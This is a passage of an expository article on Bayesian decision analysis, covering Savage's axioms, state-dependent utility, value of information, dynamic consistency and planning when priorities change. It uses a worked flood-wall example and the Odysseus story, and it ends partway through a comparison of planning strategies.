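# Bayesian decision analysis when information and priorities change over time

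## What decision analysis calculates, and what can change

Bayesian decision analysis is a method for choosing between courses of action whose outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker, who may be one person or a body such as a town council, estimates how likely the relevant events are and states how valuable each possible result would be. An analyst combines these judgements into a single number for each option and recommends the option with the highest number. Keeney (1982), in *Decision Analysis*, described the method as "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for common sense alone.

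Bayesian decision analysis treats probability as a degree of belief. The decision-maker revises her beliefs by a standard rule, Bayes's theorem, whenever evidence comes in, but she has no standard rule for revising her values. This hardly matters when the effects of a choice end the same day. But a flood wall may stand for eighty years, and the people living behind it may come to want something different from what its builders wanted.

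### Acts, states and outcomes

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) explains it with the example of making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook has three possible acts. She can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A state is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and here the two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. An act and a state together determine an outcome. For example, if the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl wastes the five good eggs and leaves no omelette, while breaking it into the saucer leaves a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash. An event is a set of states. If each of a dozen eggs could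 be good or rotten, there would be 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" would contain twelve of them.

Formally, an act is a list that pairs every state with an outcome. The cook chooses the act but does not control the state.

### Probability and utility

To compare acts, she needs to judge how likely the egg is to be rotten. A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, and it is usually defined through betting. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, defines it as the price the person regards as fair for a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 40 cents is a fair price for a one-dollar bet on rain has a probability of 0.4 for rain. Records can inform this probability, but they don't fully determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia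 of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a mountaineer who may have good weather statistics for the region but must still judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. Savage even doubted that two reasonable people with the same tastes and information would always act alike.

Utility measures how much she wants each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a lottery can put numbers on it. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and let Amsterdam have a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. She can have Bangkok for certain, or a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two when the probability of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and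 her choices among lotteries would be the same. The numbers therefore cannot show whether one person wants an outcome more than another person does. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 0.75 even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the other two cities.

Using lotteries is worth the trouble because a ranking alone is not enough to compare averages. If one pair of equally likely outcomes has rank numbers 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, so the second pair now looks better.

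With probabilities and utilities in hand, the rule is short. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × u(outcome of *a* in state *s*),

where the sum runs over all the states. The decision-maker should take the act with the highest total. When the probabilities are her own, the rule goes by the name of subjective expected utility, or SEU. The lecture notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* put figures on a two-act version of the omelette, with a probability of 0.8 that the last egg is good. Using the same bowl has a utility of 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is rotten, which gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8. A new bowl has utilities of 4 and 3, which gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. The acts tie. A cook slightly more confident in her eggs should use the same bowl, and one slightly less confident should dirty another.

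### Several attributes at once

Public decisions seldom turn on one good alone. Analysts therefore split an outcome into attributes, the respects in which they score it, such as cost or safety. In the simplest version, which Dyer and Smith (2021), in *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis*, set out, each attribute has its own score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and total utility is a weighted sum:

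u = *k*₁ × (score on attribute 1) + *k*₂ × (score on attribute 2) + …

The weights *k* add up to 1. Each is the share of total utility that the decision-maker gives to moving one attribute from its worst to its best level among the outcomes under consideration. A weight therefore depends on the range between those levels. "Safety matters more than cost" is too vague to set a weight because it doesn't specify how much safety is being compared with how much cost.

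The formula is easy to use at scale. Dyer and Smith mention a 1998 evaluation of future American air and space forces with 134 attributes, for which 200 military experts specified the attributes and weights. But the formula requires a strong condition called additive independence, which means that preferences depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately. Suppose one coin toss gives either the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both, while a second gives the best level of one and the worst of the other, with the coin deciding which. Each attribute has an even chance of its best level in both tosses, so the weighted sum rates the tosses equally. A person who dreads losing everything at once will prefer the second toss, and the weighted sum can't represent that preference. Richer formulas can, by adding products of the scores, but they require more constants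 to be assessed, four more when there are three attributes.

### Plans and trees

Savage wrote that his theory "makes no formal reference to time", yet one of the cook's acts involves a sequence of steps. If she uses the saucer, she breaks the egg into it, looks, and then adds the egg or discards it. This act is a plan, which is a rule specifying what to do at every decision point she may reach.

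A decision tree lays out a plan in order, with a fork for each choice and each chance event. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls teaching Harvard business students with a tree of four moves: a manager chooses an experiment, such as how large a sample to take, sees the result, chooses a final action, and learns the true state of affairs. The analyst works from the last choices back to the first, a procedure called backward induction. Raiffa notes that statisticians who accepted only long-run frequencies had little use for the tree because they refused to put probabilities on the experiment's result or the true state of affairs.

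Decision analysis took about half a century to develop. Frank Ramsey showed that an observer can infer a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences among gambles, and Savage later derived both from axioms about preference, as Smith and von Winterfeldt recount in *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (2004). Raiffa and his colleague Robert Schlaifer brought the theory to business managers. Ronald Howard of Stanford named the field in 1966 and helped found a consulting group. Raiffa's doctoral student Ralph Keeney did the most to develop methods for decisions with several attributes, and he and Raiffa published them as a book in 1976.

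### A town chooses a flood wall

An invented town must choose between a large and a small flood wall. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to flood risk on its river rising and 0.6 to the risk staying the same. It weights two attributes, flood protection at 0.6 and river habitat at 0.4. The scores for each attribute describe the long run and ignore the first years. The ends of each scale come from a wider set of outcomes than these two walls produce, so no score is 0.

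| | Protection if risk rises | Protection if risk stays | Habitat in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large wall | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Small wall | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The large wall has a utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 if risk rises and 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 if risk stays the same. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.656. The small wall has utilities of 0.50 and 0.86 in the same two cases, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.716. The town should build the small wall because its expected utility is higher.

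That advice depends on the probability that risk rises, *p*, and the weight on protection, *w*. The large wall's expected utility is 0.68 − 0.06*p* and the small wall's is 0.86 − 0.36*p*, so the town should build the large wall if *p* is above 0.6. With *p* held at 0.4, the large wall scores 0.30 higher on expected protection (0.96 against 0.66) and 0.60 lower on habitat. If *w* varies instead, the large wall is the better choice when 0.30*w* is greater than 0.60 × (1 − *w*), which happens when *w* is above two thirds.

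The tipping points for *p* and *w* depend on each other. The large wall is the better choice when *w* exceeds 0.6 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5*p*). At *p* = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.63, so a town that raised *p* from 0.4 to 0.5 and *w* from 0.60 to 0.64 would switch to the large wall, but neither change alone would be enough. At *p* = 1 the threshold is 0.5. A town that gives protection less than half the weight should therefore build the small wall even if it is certain that floods will get worse, so no study of the river's flood risk could change its choice.

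### Information, priorities, and the model itself

Suppose that ten years later the town regrets the small wall and wants the large one. One possible explanation is that the river gauges have recorded more high water, raising the probability of rising risk from 0.4 to 0.7. The large wall now scores 0.638 and the small wall 0.608. Nobody's wishes have changed, and Bayes's theorem specifies how much the probability should change for a given set of readings.

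Alternatively, the probability may still be 0.4 while the town's priorities have changed. Residents now give protection a weight of 0.7, and the large wall leads by 0.732 to 0.702. The method of calculation is the same, but it doesn't determine how far the weight should have moved, or whether the planners of ten years ago should have allowed for that change. Someone who saw only the switch to the large wall couldn't tell whether new gauge readings or new priorities had caused it.

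Even a recorded change in a weight is weak evidence of a change in priorities. If residents raise the weight on protection just after a flood, they may want safety more than before. They may also have learned what a flood does to a house, which is information about outcomes, or have answered the same question less consistently than last time. A weight can also change because the range of possible outcomes changes. If a new design restores so much of the river that it doubles the range of the habitat scale, and each step on the scale is worth what it was before, the weight on habitat rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the weight on protection stays at 0.6. Rescaled to a total of 1, the weights are about 0.57 for habitat and 0.43 for protection, so habitat now has the larger weight even though the residents' priorities have not changed.

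As that new design suggests, the options and events in the model can also change. Savage recommended "modest little worlds" for practical use, and distinguished neglecting differences between states from leaving states out. The town's model does both, since its event "risk rises" covers both slight and severe rises, and it omits the failure of a dam upstream. Bayes's theorem shifts probability only among the listed states, so a missing state cannot receive any. Adding the dam failure would take more than a new line in the table because, as *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* points out, acts pair states with outcomes, so a new set of states brings a new set of acts.

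Practitioners have long known about this weakness. Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, records the criticism that breaking a decision into parts and recombining them may frame it badly or exclude "soft" considerations, though he still judged the method the most effective yet devised. Raiffa was harsher about his own work, writing that his 1968 textbook "completely missed the boat" because its mathematics had displaced the question of how to identify a problem, specify objectives and generate alternatives.

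### What different kinds of evidence could show

Smith and von Winterfeldt distinguish between normative research on what rational choice requires, descriptive research on what people do, and prescriptive work to help people decide better. They place decision analysis mainly in the prescriptive group, where it is judged by whether decision-makers find it useful and whether they decide better with it, which is much harder to establish.

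Mathematical argument in decision analysis is normative. It can show what a decision-maker is committed to if she accepts certain axioms, including what she should do now if she expects her priorities to change. It cannot prove that she accepts those axioms or that her stated weights reflect her actual priorities.

Measuring how priorities change requires asking people. In a controlled experiment, researchers can obtain the same person's utilities or weights by two methods in one sitting. Her priorities have had little time to change, so most of the difference between her answers must come from the measurement. A shift of the same size over several years would therefore be weak evidence that her priorities had changed. Surveys that question the same people again after months or years can show how far stated priorities drift, provided the drift is larger than this measurement noise.

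Experiments and surveys don't show what an institution does with its model after the answers change. One programme has used the method to set duck hunting rules in the United States for three decades, which is long enough to see whether officials revised their objectives as well as their estimates. However, no comparable programme ran without the method. The choice of an airport for Mexico City was a single large decision, and a report describes what followed. One such case can show that later events sometimes overturn a recommendation, but it can't show how often this happens.

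## What the axioms prove, and how a plan absorbs new evidence

Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, without asking her to state probabilities or utilities. He proved that if those preferences meet six conditions, she chooses as though she had one set of probabilities and one utility scale and always took the act with the highest expected utility. This result, called a representation theorem, gives a reason to use expected utility rather than some other formula. Later theorists extended it from single choices to plans.

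### Savage's six axioms

Write *f* ≽ *g* when a person likes act *f* at least as much as act *g*, and *f* ≻ *g* when she strictly prefers it. The letters *x* and *y* stand for outcomes, and also for the acts that yield those outcomes in every state. The act *fEh* has the outcomes of *f* if event *E* happens and those of *h* if it does not. In this notation the axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one by one, are:

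| Axiom | Condition | Its work in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| P1, ordering | Either *f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*; if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h* | Puts all acts in a single ranking |
| P2, sure-thing principle | *fEh* ≽ *gEh* exactly when *fEk* ≽ *gEk* | Allows comparison event by event, so that values add up |
| P3, state neutrality | Unless she is certain that *E* will not happen, *xEh* ≽ *yEh* exactly when *x* ≽ *y* | Keeps the ranking of outcomes the same in every state |
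| P4, neutrality of prizes | If *x* ≻ *y* and *x′* ≻ *y′*, then *xAy* ≽ *xBy* exactly when *x′Ay′* ≽ *x′By′* | Allows bets to reveal which event she thinks likelier |
| P5, non-triviality | *f* ≻ *g* for at least one pair of acts | Excludes a person who is indifferent to everything |
| P6, small events | If *f* ≻ *g*, then for any *x* the states divide into finitely many events, each so small that substituting *x* there, in either act, leaves the preference as it was | Turns "likelier than" into numbers |

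The sure-thing principle lets a person ignore whatever two acts have in common. If two designs for a flood wall perform identically when flood risk stays the same, the town can compare them only by how they perform when the risk rises. P4 connects preference with belief. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if a coin lands heads should also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is a holiday, and Savage takes this preference to mean that she thinks rain is more likely than heads.

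The first five axioms only rank events from less to more likely. P6 turns this ranking into numerical probabilities, because it implies that there are events as improbable as one likes. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. An observer can find her probability of rain to within about one part in a thousand by comparing a bet on rain with bets on larger and larger collections of these sequences. More tosses would make the estimate more precise.

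Anyone whose preferences satisfy all six axioms has exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u*, such that

*f* ≽ *g* exactly when Σ P(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ P(*s*) × u(*g*(*s*)).

The utility function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning that any other scale that fits her preferences equals *a* × *u* + *b* for some positive *a* and some *b*. Ratios between differences in utility stay the same on every such scale. For the traveller who put Bangkok at 0.75, the gain from Amsterdam to Bangkok is therefore always three times the gain from Bangkok to Cardiff.

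### Whether to accept the axioms

The proof is valid, but a reader may still reject a premise. Completeness, the first half of P1, is hard to defend for some of the comparisons that public bodies face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Transitivity, the other half, is easier to defend. Suppose a person likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She can swap A for B and B for C, then pay to get A back, which leaves her with what she started with but less money.

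The sure-thing principle has drawn the most criticism, largely because of an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, a person chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, which pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. She then chooses again, but now tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the safe $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble on $2,500 in the second. The principle forbids this combination, because the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same.

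Savage himself had reported such preferences but decided that they were a mistake, as Hammond (2022) recounts in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. He compared himself to a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the extra cost seems small, and then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Others who have such preferences have kept them and rejected the axiom.

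### Roulette wheels and horse races

Savage's proof needs infinitely many states. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a version that works with a handful, by adding a random device whose odds everybody accepts. They called a gamble with known odds a roulette lottery, and a gamble on an uncertain state of the world a horse lottery. An act now assigns to each state *s* a roulette lottery λₛ over outcomes. Let αλ + (1 − α)ν be the lottery that gives λ with probability α and ν otherwise. Besides a complete and transitive ranking with at least one strict preference in it, the theorem needs three conditions:

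- Independence: for any α strictly between 0 and 1, λ ≽ μ exactly when αλ + (1 − α)ν ≽ αμ + (1 − α)ν.
- Continuity: if λ ≻ μ ≻ ν, some mixture of λ and ν is exactly as good as μ.
- State independence: she ranks roulette lotteries in the same way in every state she considers possible.

She then ranks her options by Σₛ P(*s*) Σᵧ λₛ(*y*) u(*y*), which averages utility over the wheel's outcomes within each state and then across states.

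If a decision maker's preferences satisfy independence and continuity, a sum with one term for each state can represent them. Each term mixes how likely the state is with how much she cares about what happens in it. Adding state independence makes every term a multiple of a single utility function. In the theorem, the multipliers, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as her probabilities.

Some people doubt the continuity axiom because, they say, no odds would make them risk death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. State independence is harder to defend, and the economist Edi Karni has spent much of his career on it.

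### One set of choices, many probabilities

A person may rank outcomes in the same order in every state and still care about them more in some states than in others. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, argues that Savage's probabilities are unique only under the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this convention, and no choice among Savage's acts could test it. We can divide the utilities in each state *s* by any positive number γ(*s*), multiply that state's probability by γ(*s*), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every product of probability and utility then changes by the same factor, so the person's preferences stay the same.

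The invented town with the flood wall assigned a probability of 0.4 to rising risk, and its expected utilities were 0.656 for the large wall and 0.716 for the small one. Let γ be 1.5 if risk rises and 1 if it stays the same. The probability of rising risk becomes 0.5, and the utilities if risk rises shrink by a third. The expected utilities are now 0.547 for the large wall and 0.597 for the small one, which are the old totals divided by 1.2. The town may therefore believe the probability is 0.4 and care equally about both futures, or believe it is 0.5 and care less about the future with more floods, perhaps because it expects many residents to have left by then. No choice between walls, or between any other acts of this kind, could show which description is correct.

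The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the town cannot rescue the theorem by describing outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state. If lemonade is better on hot days, "lemonade in hot weather" has to be a separate outcome. But Savage requires preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including an impossible act that delivers lemonade in hot weather when the day is cold.

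### How Bayes's theorem follows from keeping to a plan

The sure-thing principle also gives a meaning to preferences that depend on news. Say that a person prefers *f* to *g* given *E* if she prefers *fEh* to *gEh*. By P2 it makes no difference which *h* she uses. When she compares the expected utilities of *fEh* and *gEh*, the states outside *E* cancel, and what remains is

Σ P(*s*) × [u(*f*(*s*)) − u(*g*(*s*))], summed over the states in *E*.

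Dividing by P(*E*) doesn't change any ranking, and it turns each P(*s*) into P(*s*) ÷ P(*E*), the conditional probability of *s* given *E*. So her preferences today about what to do if *E* happens follow expected utility with these conditional probabilities and the same *u*.

All of this concerns the preferences she holds before any news. Extending it to her later choices requires dynamic consistency, which means that on learning *E* she still wants what she planned for that case. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, proves in his own framework that a person is dynamically consistent exactly when her later preferences use the conditional probabilities and the original utilities.

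Suppose the town watches its river for ten years. Suppose also that a wet decade has a probability of 0.8 if flood risk is rising and 0.3 if it is not. There are four combined states. Rising risk with a wet decade has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and unchanged risk with a wet decade has 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With a dry decade, the probabilities are 0.08 for rising risk and 0.42 for unchanged risk. If the decade is wet, the town applies Bayes's theorem by ruling out the dry states and rescaling the other two to sum to 1, which gives rising risk a probability of 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64.

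| What the town knows | Probability of rising risk | Large wall | Small wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.40 | 0.656 | 0.716 |
| The decade was wet | 0.64 | 0.642 | 0.630 |
| The decade was dry | 0.16 | 0.670 | 0.802 |

After a wet decade the town should build the large wall, and after a dry one the small wall.

Under the alternative description of the town, the prior of 0.5 rises to a posterior of about 0.73 after a wet decade. With that description's different utilities, the preferred choice also switches to the large wall. Karni proves that, within Savage's framework, an analyst who has the wrong prior and utilities that compensate for it still predicts the right preferences after any news.

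### When the wrong prior does damage

That protection disappears once a person's own actions affect the odds. Savage's theory already has trouble with such cases, because the sure-thing principle is plausible only if the states do not depend on the act. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to eighty" as a state. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 lets probabilities depend on acts, but under it preferences do not determine a unique probability function. Two functions can fit the same preferences and differ on which of two events is more likely.

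Insurance is a standard case, since a client's precautions alter the chance of a loss and the insurer cannot observe them. Karni (2008), in *On Optimal Insurance in the Presence of Moral Hazard*, examined what happens when the insurer misidentifies the client's prior. Even if the insurer knows exactly how she ranks policies today, it will update the wrong prior and mispredict her new preferences when news calls for a new policy. In Karni's summary, the insurer may then offer a policy that she would accept but that no longer gives her enough incentive to take precautions.

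Karni works through the same mechanism with a boat race. Three boats compete for prizes of 1,000 for first place, 500 for second and nothing for third. An owner cannot see how hard his skipper trains the crew, so he makes the skipper's pay depend on the finishing place. The owner assumes that the skipper shares his probabilities and cares only about money and effort. In fact, the skipper also wants to win, and he values a given payment four times as much after finishing first as after finishing second.

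| | First, second, third after hard training | First, second, third after light training |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's probabilities | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 |
| Skipper's probabilities | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.07, 0.35, 0.58 |

Both sets of probabilities, each with its own utilities, fit all the skipper's initial preferences, and under the original contract he trains hard, as the owner expects. Then a rival boat withdraws, so third place is no longer possible. Hard training now raises the chance of winning from 0.43 to 0.80 by the owner's updated figures, and from 0.16 to 0.50 by the skipper's. The owner offers a new contract that pays 143.69 for a win and 137.31 for second place, expecting hard training and a profit of about 758. The skipper accepts but trains lightly, because light training gives him an expected utility of 16.59, compared with 16.47 for hard training. The owner's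 expected profit is then only about 574 by the owner's probabilities.

Both men applied Bayes's theorem correctly, and the owner was right about the skipper's initial preferences. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, had already found that a contract based on wrong assumptions about an agent's beliefs can lead him to act against his employer's interest.

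Karni addresses this problem by observing more kinds of choice. If an analyst sees which actions people take, how they bet on the results, and how both change with new information, then under fairly demanding conditions only one set of probabilities fits their choices. The analyst can then test the convention about utility instead of assuming it. The problem is milder for the town, because building a wall doesn't change the rainfall upstream.

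### Solving the tree, and what evidence is worth

Should the town watch the river before it builds? Backward induction gives the answer. At the last choice after a wet decade the town compares 0.642 with 0.630 and keeps 0.642. After a dry decade it keeps 0.802. Moving back one step, it averages these two figures, because wet and dry decades each have a probability of 0.5, and gets 0.722. At the first choice it compares 0.722 for watching with 0.716 for building the small wall at once. The value of information is the difference, 0.006. In general, for a message *z* about the world,

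value of information = E_z[max EU after *z*] − max EU now,

where E_z averages over the messages that may arrive. Under a fixed utility function this is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what she has learned.

Knowing for certain whether flood risk was rising would be worth 0.048 to the town, eight times the 0.006 it would gain from ten years of gauge readings. The scores exclude the first years, so the 0.006 doesn't account for the loss from going a decade without a wall. If that loss is greater than 0.006, the town should build now.

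The value of studying the river also depends on the town's priorities, so a town that is unsure of its future priorities is also unsure how much the study is worth. With a weight of 0.55 on flood protection, the town would build the small wall even after a wet decade, so the readings are worth nothing. With a weight of 0.65, they are worth about 0.03, five times as much as at 0.60.

Analysts run the same calculation on much larger problems. Langtry and Choudhary (2025), in *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks*, modelled an industrial site near Rotterdam that would combine wind turbines, solar panels and energy storage. Nobody knows how well large storage systems will perform in the 2030s, and published estimates of the capital cost of lithium-ion batteries alone range from 150 to 600 euros per kilowatt-hour. Resizing the equipment after learning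 more about efficiency, lifetime and cost lowered total costs by 18 per cent on average. Keeping the option to switch to another storage technology saved a further 13 per cent, much more than the option cost. Using two storage technologies from the outset cut costs by 14 per cent, and the option to switch was then no longer worth its price.

These percentages come from a model. Langtry and Choudhary found no data on how much the research would reveal, so they tried a range of values. They also defined success as low cost throughout, so their figures measure the value of being able to adapt to new facts about storage, but not to a later owner with different priorities.

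### Hammond's consequentialist argument

The derivation of Bayes's theorem relied heavily on dynamic consistency, which needs its own argument. Peter Hammond, an economist at Warwick, has developed one since the 1980s. His consequentialist hypothesis is that only consequences should explain behaviour. It must be possible to explain whatever a person does in a decision tree as a choice from the set of consequences the tree makes available, and the same must hold in every part of the tree she may reach.

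The hypothesis leads to the independence axiom in a few steps. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the national government pays for the town to relocate. If it does not, the town chooses between a large and a small wall. At that point only the two walls are available, and the town picks the small one if it prefers it. Before the toss, the town therefore faces the gamble "relocation or the small wall", although "relocation or the large wall" was also available. If it preferred the gamble with the large wall at that stage, its later choice would leave it with the gamble it liked less, a result it could have foreseen regretting. Its ranking of the gambles must therefore match its ranking of the walls, whatever it would get if the coin landed the other way. The same argument gives the sure-thing principle when an uncertain event, such as an election result, replaces the coin.

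Hammond recasts the argument in terms of predictable regret, which is regret over a mistake the person could have foreseen, as in Savage's car radio example, rather than over bad luck. He assumes that, for each event, the person ranks the consequences possible under it. These rankings are "prerational" if some way of behaving avoids predictable regret in every finite decision tree. He proves that they are prerational if and only if each ranking is complete, is transitive and satisfies independence, and together they satisfy a strict sure-thing principle. Adding continuity, some variation in preference and a form of state independence yields subjective expected utility, with conditional probabilities that obey Bayes's rule and are never zero.

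Hammond's earlier work sometimes assumed dynamic consistency. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, a paper mainly about trees that grow unpredictably, Hammond (2026) explains how the newer approach does without the assumption. A plan made at the start of a tree settles only the first move. At every later decision point the person in effect faces a new tree, and Hammond defines her actual behaviour there as the move she then makes, regardless of her earlier intentions. Since the definition does not involve plans, behaviour cannot conflict with them, and he describes dynamic consistency as satisfied "by construction".

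This does not guarantee that people will do what they planned. Hammond writes that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent over time, but he treats this as irrelevant. His argument depends on requiring the same rankings to explain behaviour in the whole decision tree and in each of its parts. A person who sticks to an earlier plan out of resolve, when she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh, violates that requirement, but she may not agree that she has made a mistake.

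### Today's conditional probability and tomorrow's belief

In *Temporal coherence*, the statistician Michael Goldstein doubts that even beliefs must follow the plan. He starts from what a conditional probability means as a bet. The town's 0.64 is its fair price today for a ticket that pays 1 if flood risk is rising, with a refund if the decade is not wet. That price describes the town's present attitude to the bet. After ten wet years the town may believe something different, since by then it may have learned things that it never thought of including. Goldstein compares this to Dr Jekyll's judgements today and Mr Hyde's tomorrow, which may each be coherent yet unrelated.

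He connects the two dates with a weaker condition, the temporal sure preference principle. If a person knows now that at some later time she will not strictly prefer penalty B to penalty A, she should not strictly prefer B to A today. Goldstein does not call this a requirement of rationality. Dr Jekyll may know what Mr Hyde will prefer and reasonably consider Hyde's judgement inferior. But the principle is plausible in many situations, and it has a definite consequence. When exactly one of several possible observations D will occur, and B is the quantity in question,

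actual later expectation of B = E(B | D) + R,

where R is a remainder whose expected value today is zero, whichever observation arrives.

To see why, suppose the town faces a penalty equal to the squared error of its future probability, and expects its figure after a wet decade to be too high by 0.05 on average. It could decide now to subtract 0.05 from whatever figure it then had, which would lower the expected penalty in that case by 0.05², or 0.0025. It would then know of a better estimate than its own future judgement, contrary to the principle. So 0.64 is the town's best forecast of what it will believe after a wet decade, though its actual belief may turn out to be 0.55 or 0.75.

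Goldstein uses lottery tickets for a single prize as the penalties, so that changes in preference between them reflect changes in probability and not in utility. Shifting tastes therefore don't affect the result, but the zero-average remainder concerns only beliefs. The result does not imply that today's weight on flood protection is the best forecast of the weight ten years from now.

### Which sequences of choices a Bayesian could have made

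If unforeseen news can move beliefs so freely, could any series of choices count against the Bayesian model? *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) answers this for an observer who knows a person's utility function but not her prior or what she learned along the way. In one example, a project has two rounds of investment that cost 1 each, and it returns 4 if conditions turn out good and nothing if they turn out bad. A chief executive pays for the first round and then pulls out, losing 1. Never investing would have been better in both states, but each of her decisions may have been reasonable when she made it, if she had good news before the first round and bad news after it.

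Their theorem uses deviation rules to separate such cases from real mistakes. A deviation rule is an instruction for changing a person's choices. It may depend on what she has done so far, but not on what she will do later. An observer can exclude a sequence of choices if and only if some deviation rule improves it in every state without making any other sequence worse. No deviation rule meets this test for the chief executive's choices. The rule "Do not invest" would have to apply in the first round, before anyone could tell whether she would continue, so it would cost her the profit of 2 in the cases where she continued and conditions were good.

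Other choices fail the test. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies and earns 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait, which multiplies its earnings by a discount factor δ. Waiting earns at most 5δ, while choosing now by coin toss earns an expected 4 whichever technology is right. No information could justify waiting if δ is below 0.8.

Data on many decision-makers allow sharper tests. In the investment example, at most two-thirds of firms can rationally invest and then pull out. Pulling out loses 1, so if a larger share did it, the average return would be negative even if every other firm continued and earned 2, and the firms would have done better not to invest. If an observer finds that more than two-thirds pulled out, either the firms are not Bayesian or their utilities differ from those the observer assumed.

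By this standard, a single town's switch from the small wall to the large one reveals little about its priorities. If hundreds of towns switched more often than any evidence could explain, that would reveal more, but only to an observer who already knew the towns' original priorities.

### What may change between dates

Savage's axioms apply to a person's preferences at one time. A town could put a weight of 0.6 on flood protection today and 0.7 in ten years, and so choose a different wall on the same evidence, while satisfying all six axioms on both dates.

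Dynamic consistency would rule out such a change, but it is an additional premise, and the theorems that connect choices at different dates assume both it and fixed tastes. Karni's definition of a Bayesian requires that information affect beliefs but not tastes. Hammond gives each event one ranking of consequences, and in his decision trees the event changes only when the person learns something. If a town's priorities changed while its gauge readings stayed the same, it would need two rankings for one event, which Hammond's framework does not allow.

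## Planning when later priorities are expected to differ

Suppose the town with the flood wall gives flood protection a weight of 0.6 today and expects to give it 0.8 in ten years, when more families with young children will live near the river. It expects no new information about the river, so it will have no reason to revise its probabilities using Bayes's theorem. The town must choose a wall today even though it expects its utility function to change.

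### Odysseus and the Sirens

The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing so beautifully that sailors who hear them stay on the island and die there. Hammond draws the sailor's choice as a decision tree. The sailor can avoid the island and get home late, or he can go near it. If he goes near, he then chooses whether to sail on, which gets him home early, or stay and listen, which kills him. Out at sea he would rather sail on, but once he is within earshot he would rather stay.

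A naive planner picks the plan he likes best now, which is to sail near the island and then continue, and assumes he will carry it out. He abandons it when he gets there and dies on the island. A sophisticated planner works out what he will want at each later point, rules out every plan he would abandon, and picks the best of the rest, which is to take the long way round. A resolute planner adopts the same plan as the naive one but keeps to it, whatever he wants by then.

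A planner can also precommit, which means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it so that she will follow her current plan. Odysseus did this when he plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Strotz's (1956) *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* opens with those orders and calls the tactic precommitment. In his discussion of saving and spending, the "spendthrift" is a naive planner who keeps revising her budget without expecting to, while the "thrifty" person makes a budget that allows for the chance that she won't stick to it.

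The story is a case of changing tastes because a well-informed sailor learns nothing from the song. He already knew that staying would kill him. Hammond likens him to the "potential addict" of his own 1976 work, who would like to try a drug and stop but will want more once he has tried it. (Hammond now also uses the Sirens to show what happens when a sailor's tree leaves out the danger altogether.)

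### Which wall each planner builds

The town can build the large wall now, or build the small one and decide in ten years whether to extend it. An extended wall performs like the large one, but building twice lowers the town's utility by 0.05.

| Plan | Utility by today's weight (0.6) | Utility by the later weight (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Large wall | 0.656 | 0.808 |
| Small wall, later extended | 0.606 | 0.758 |
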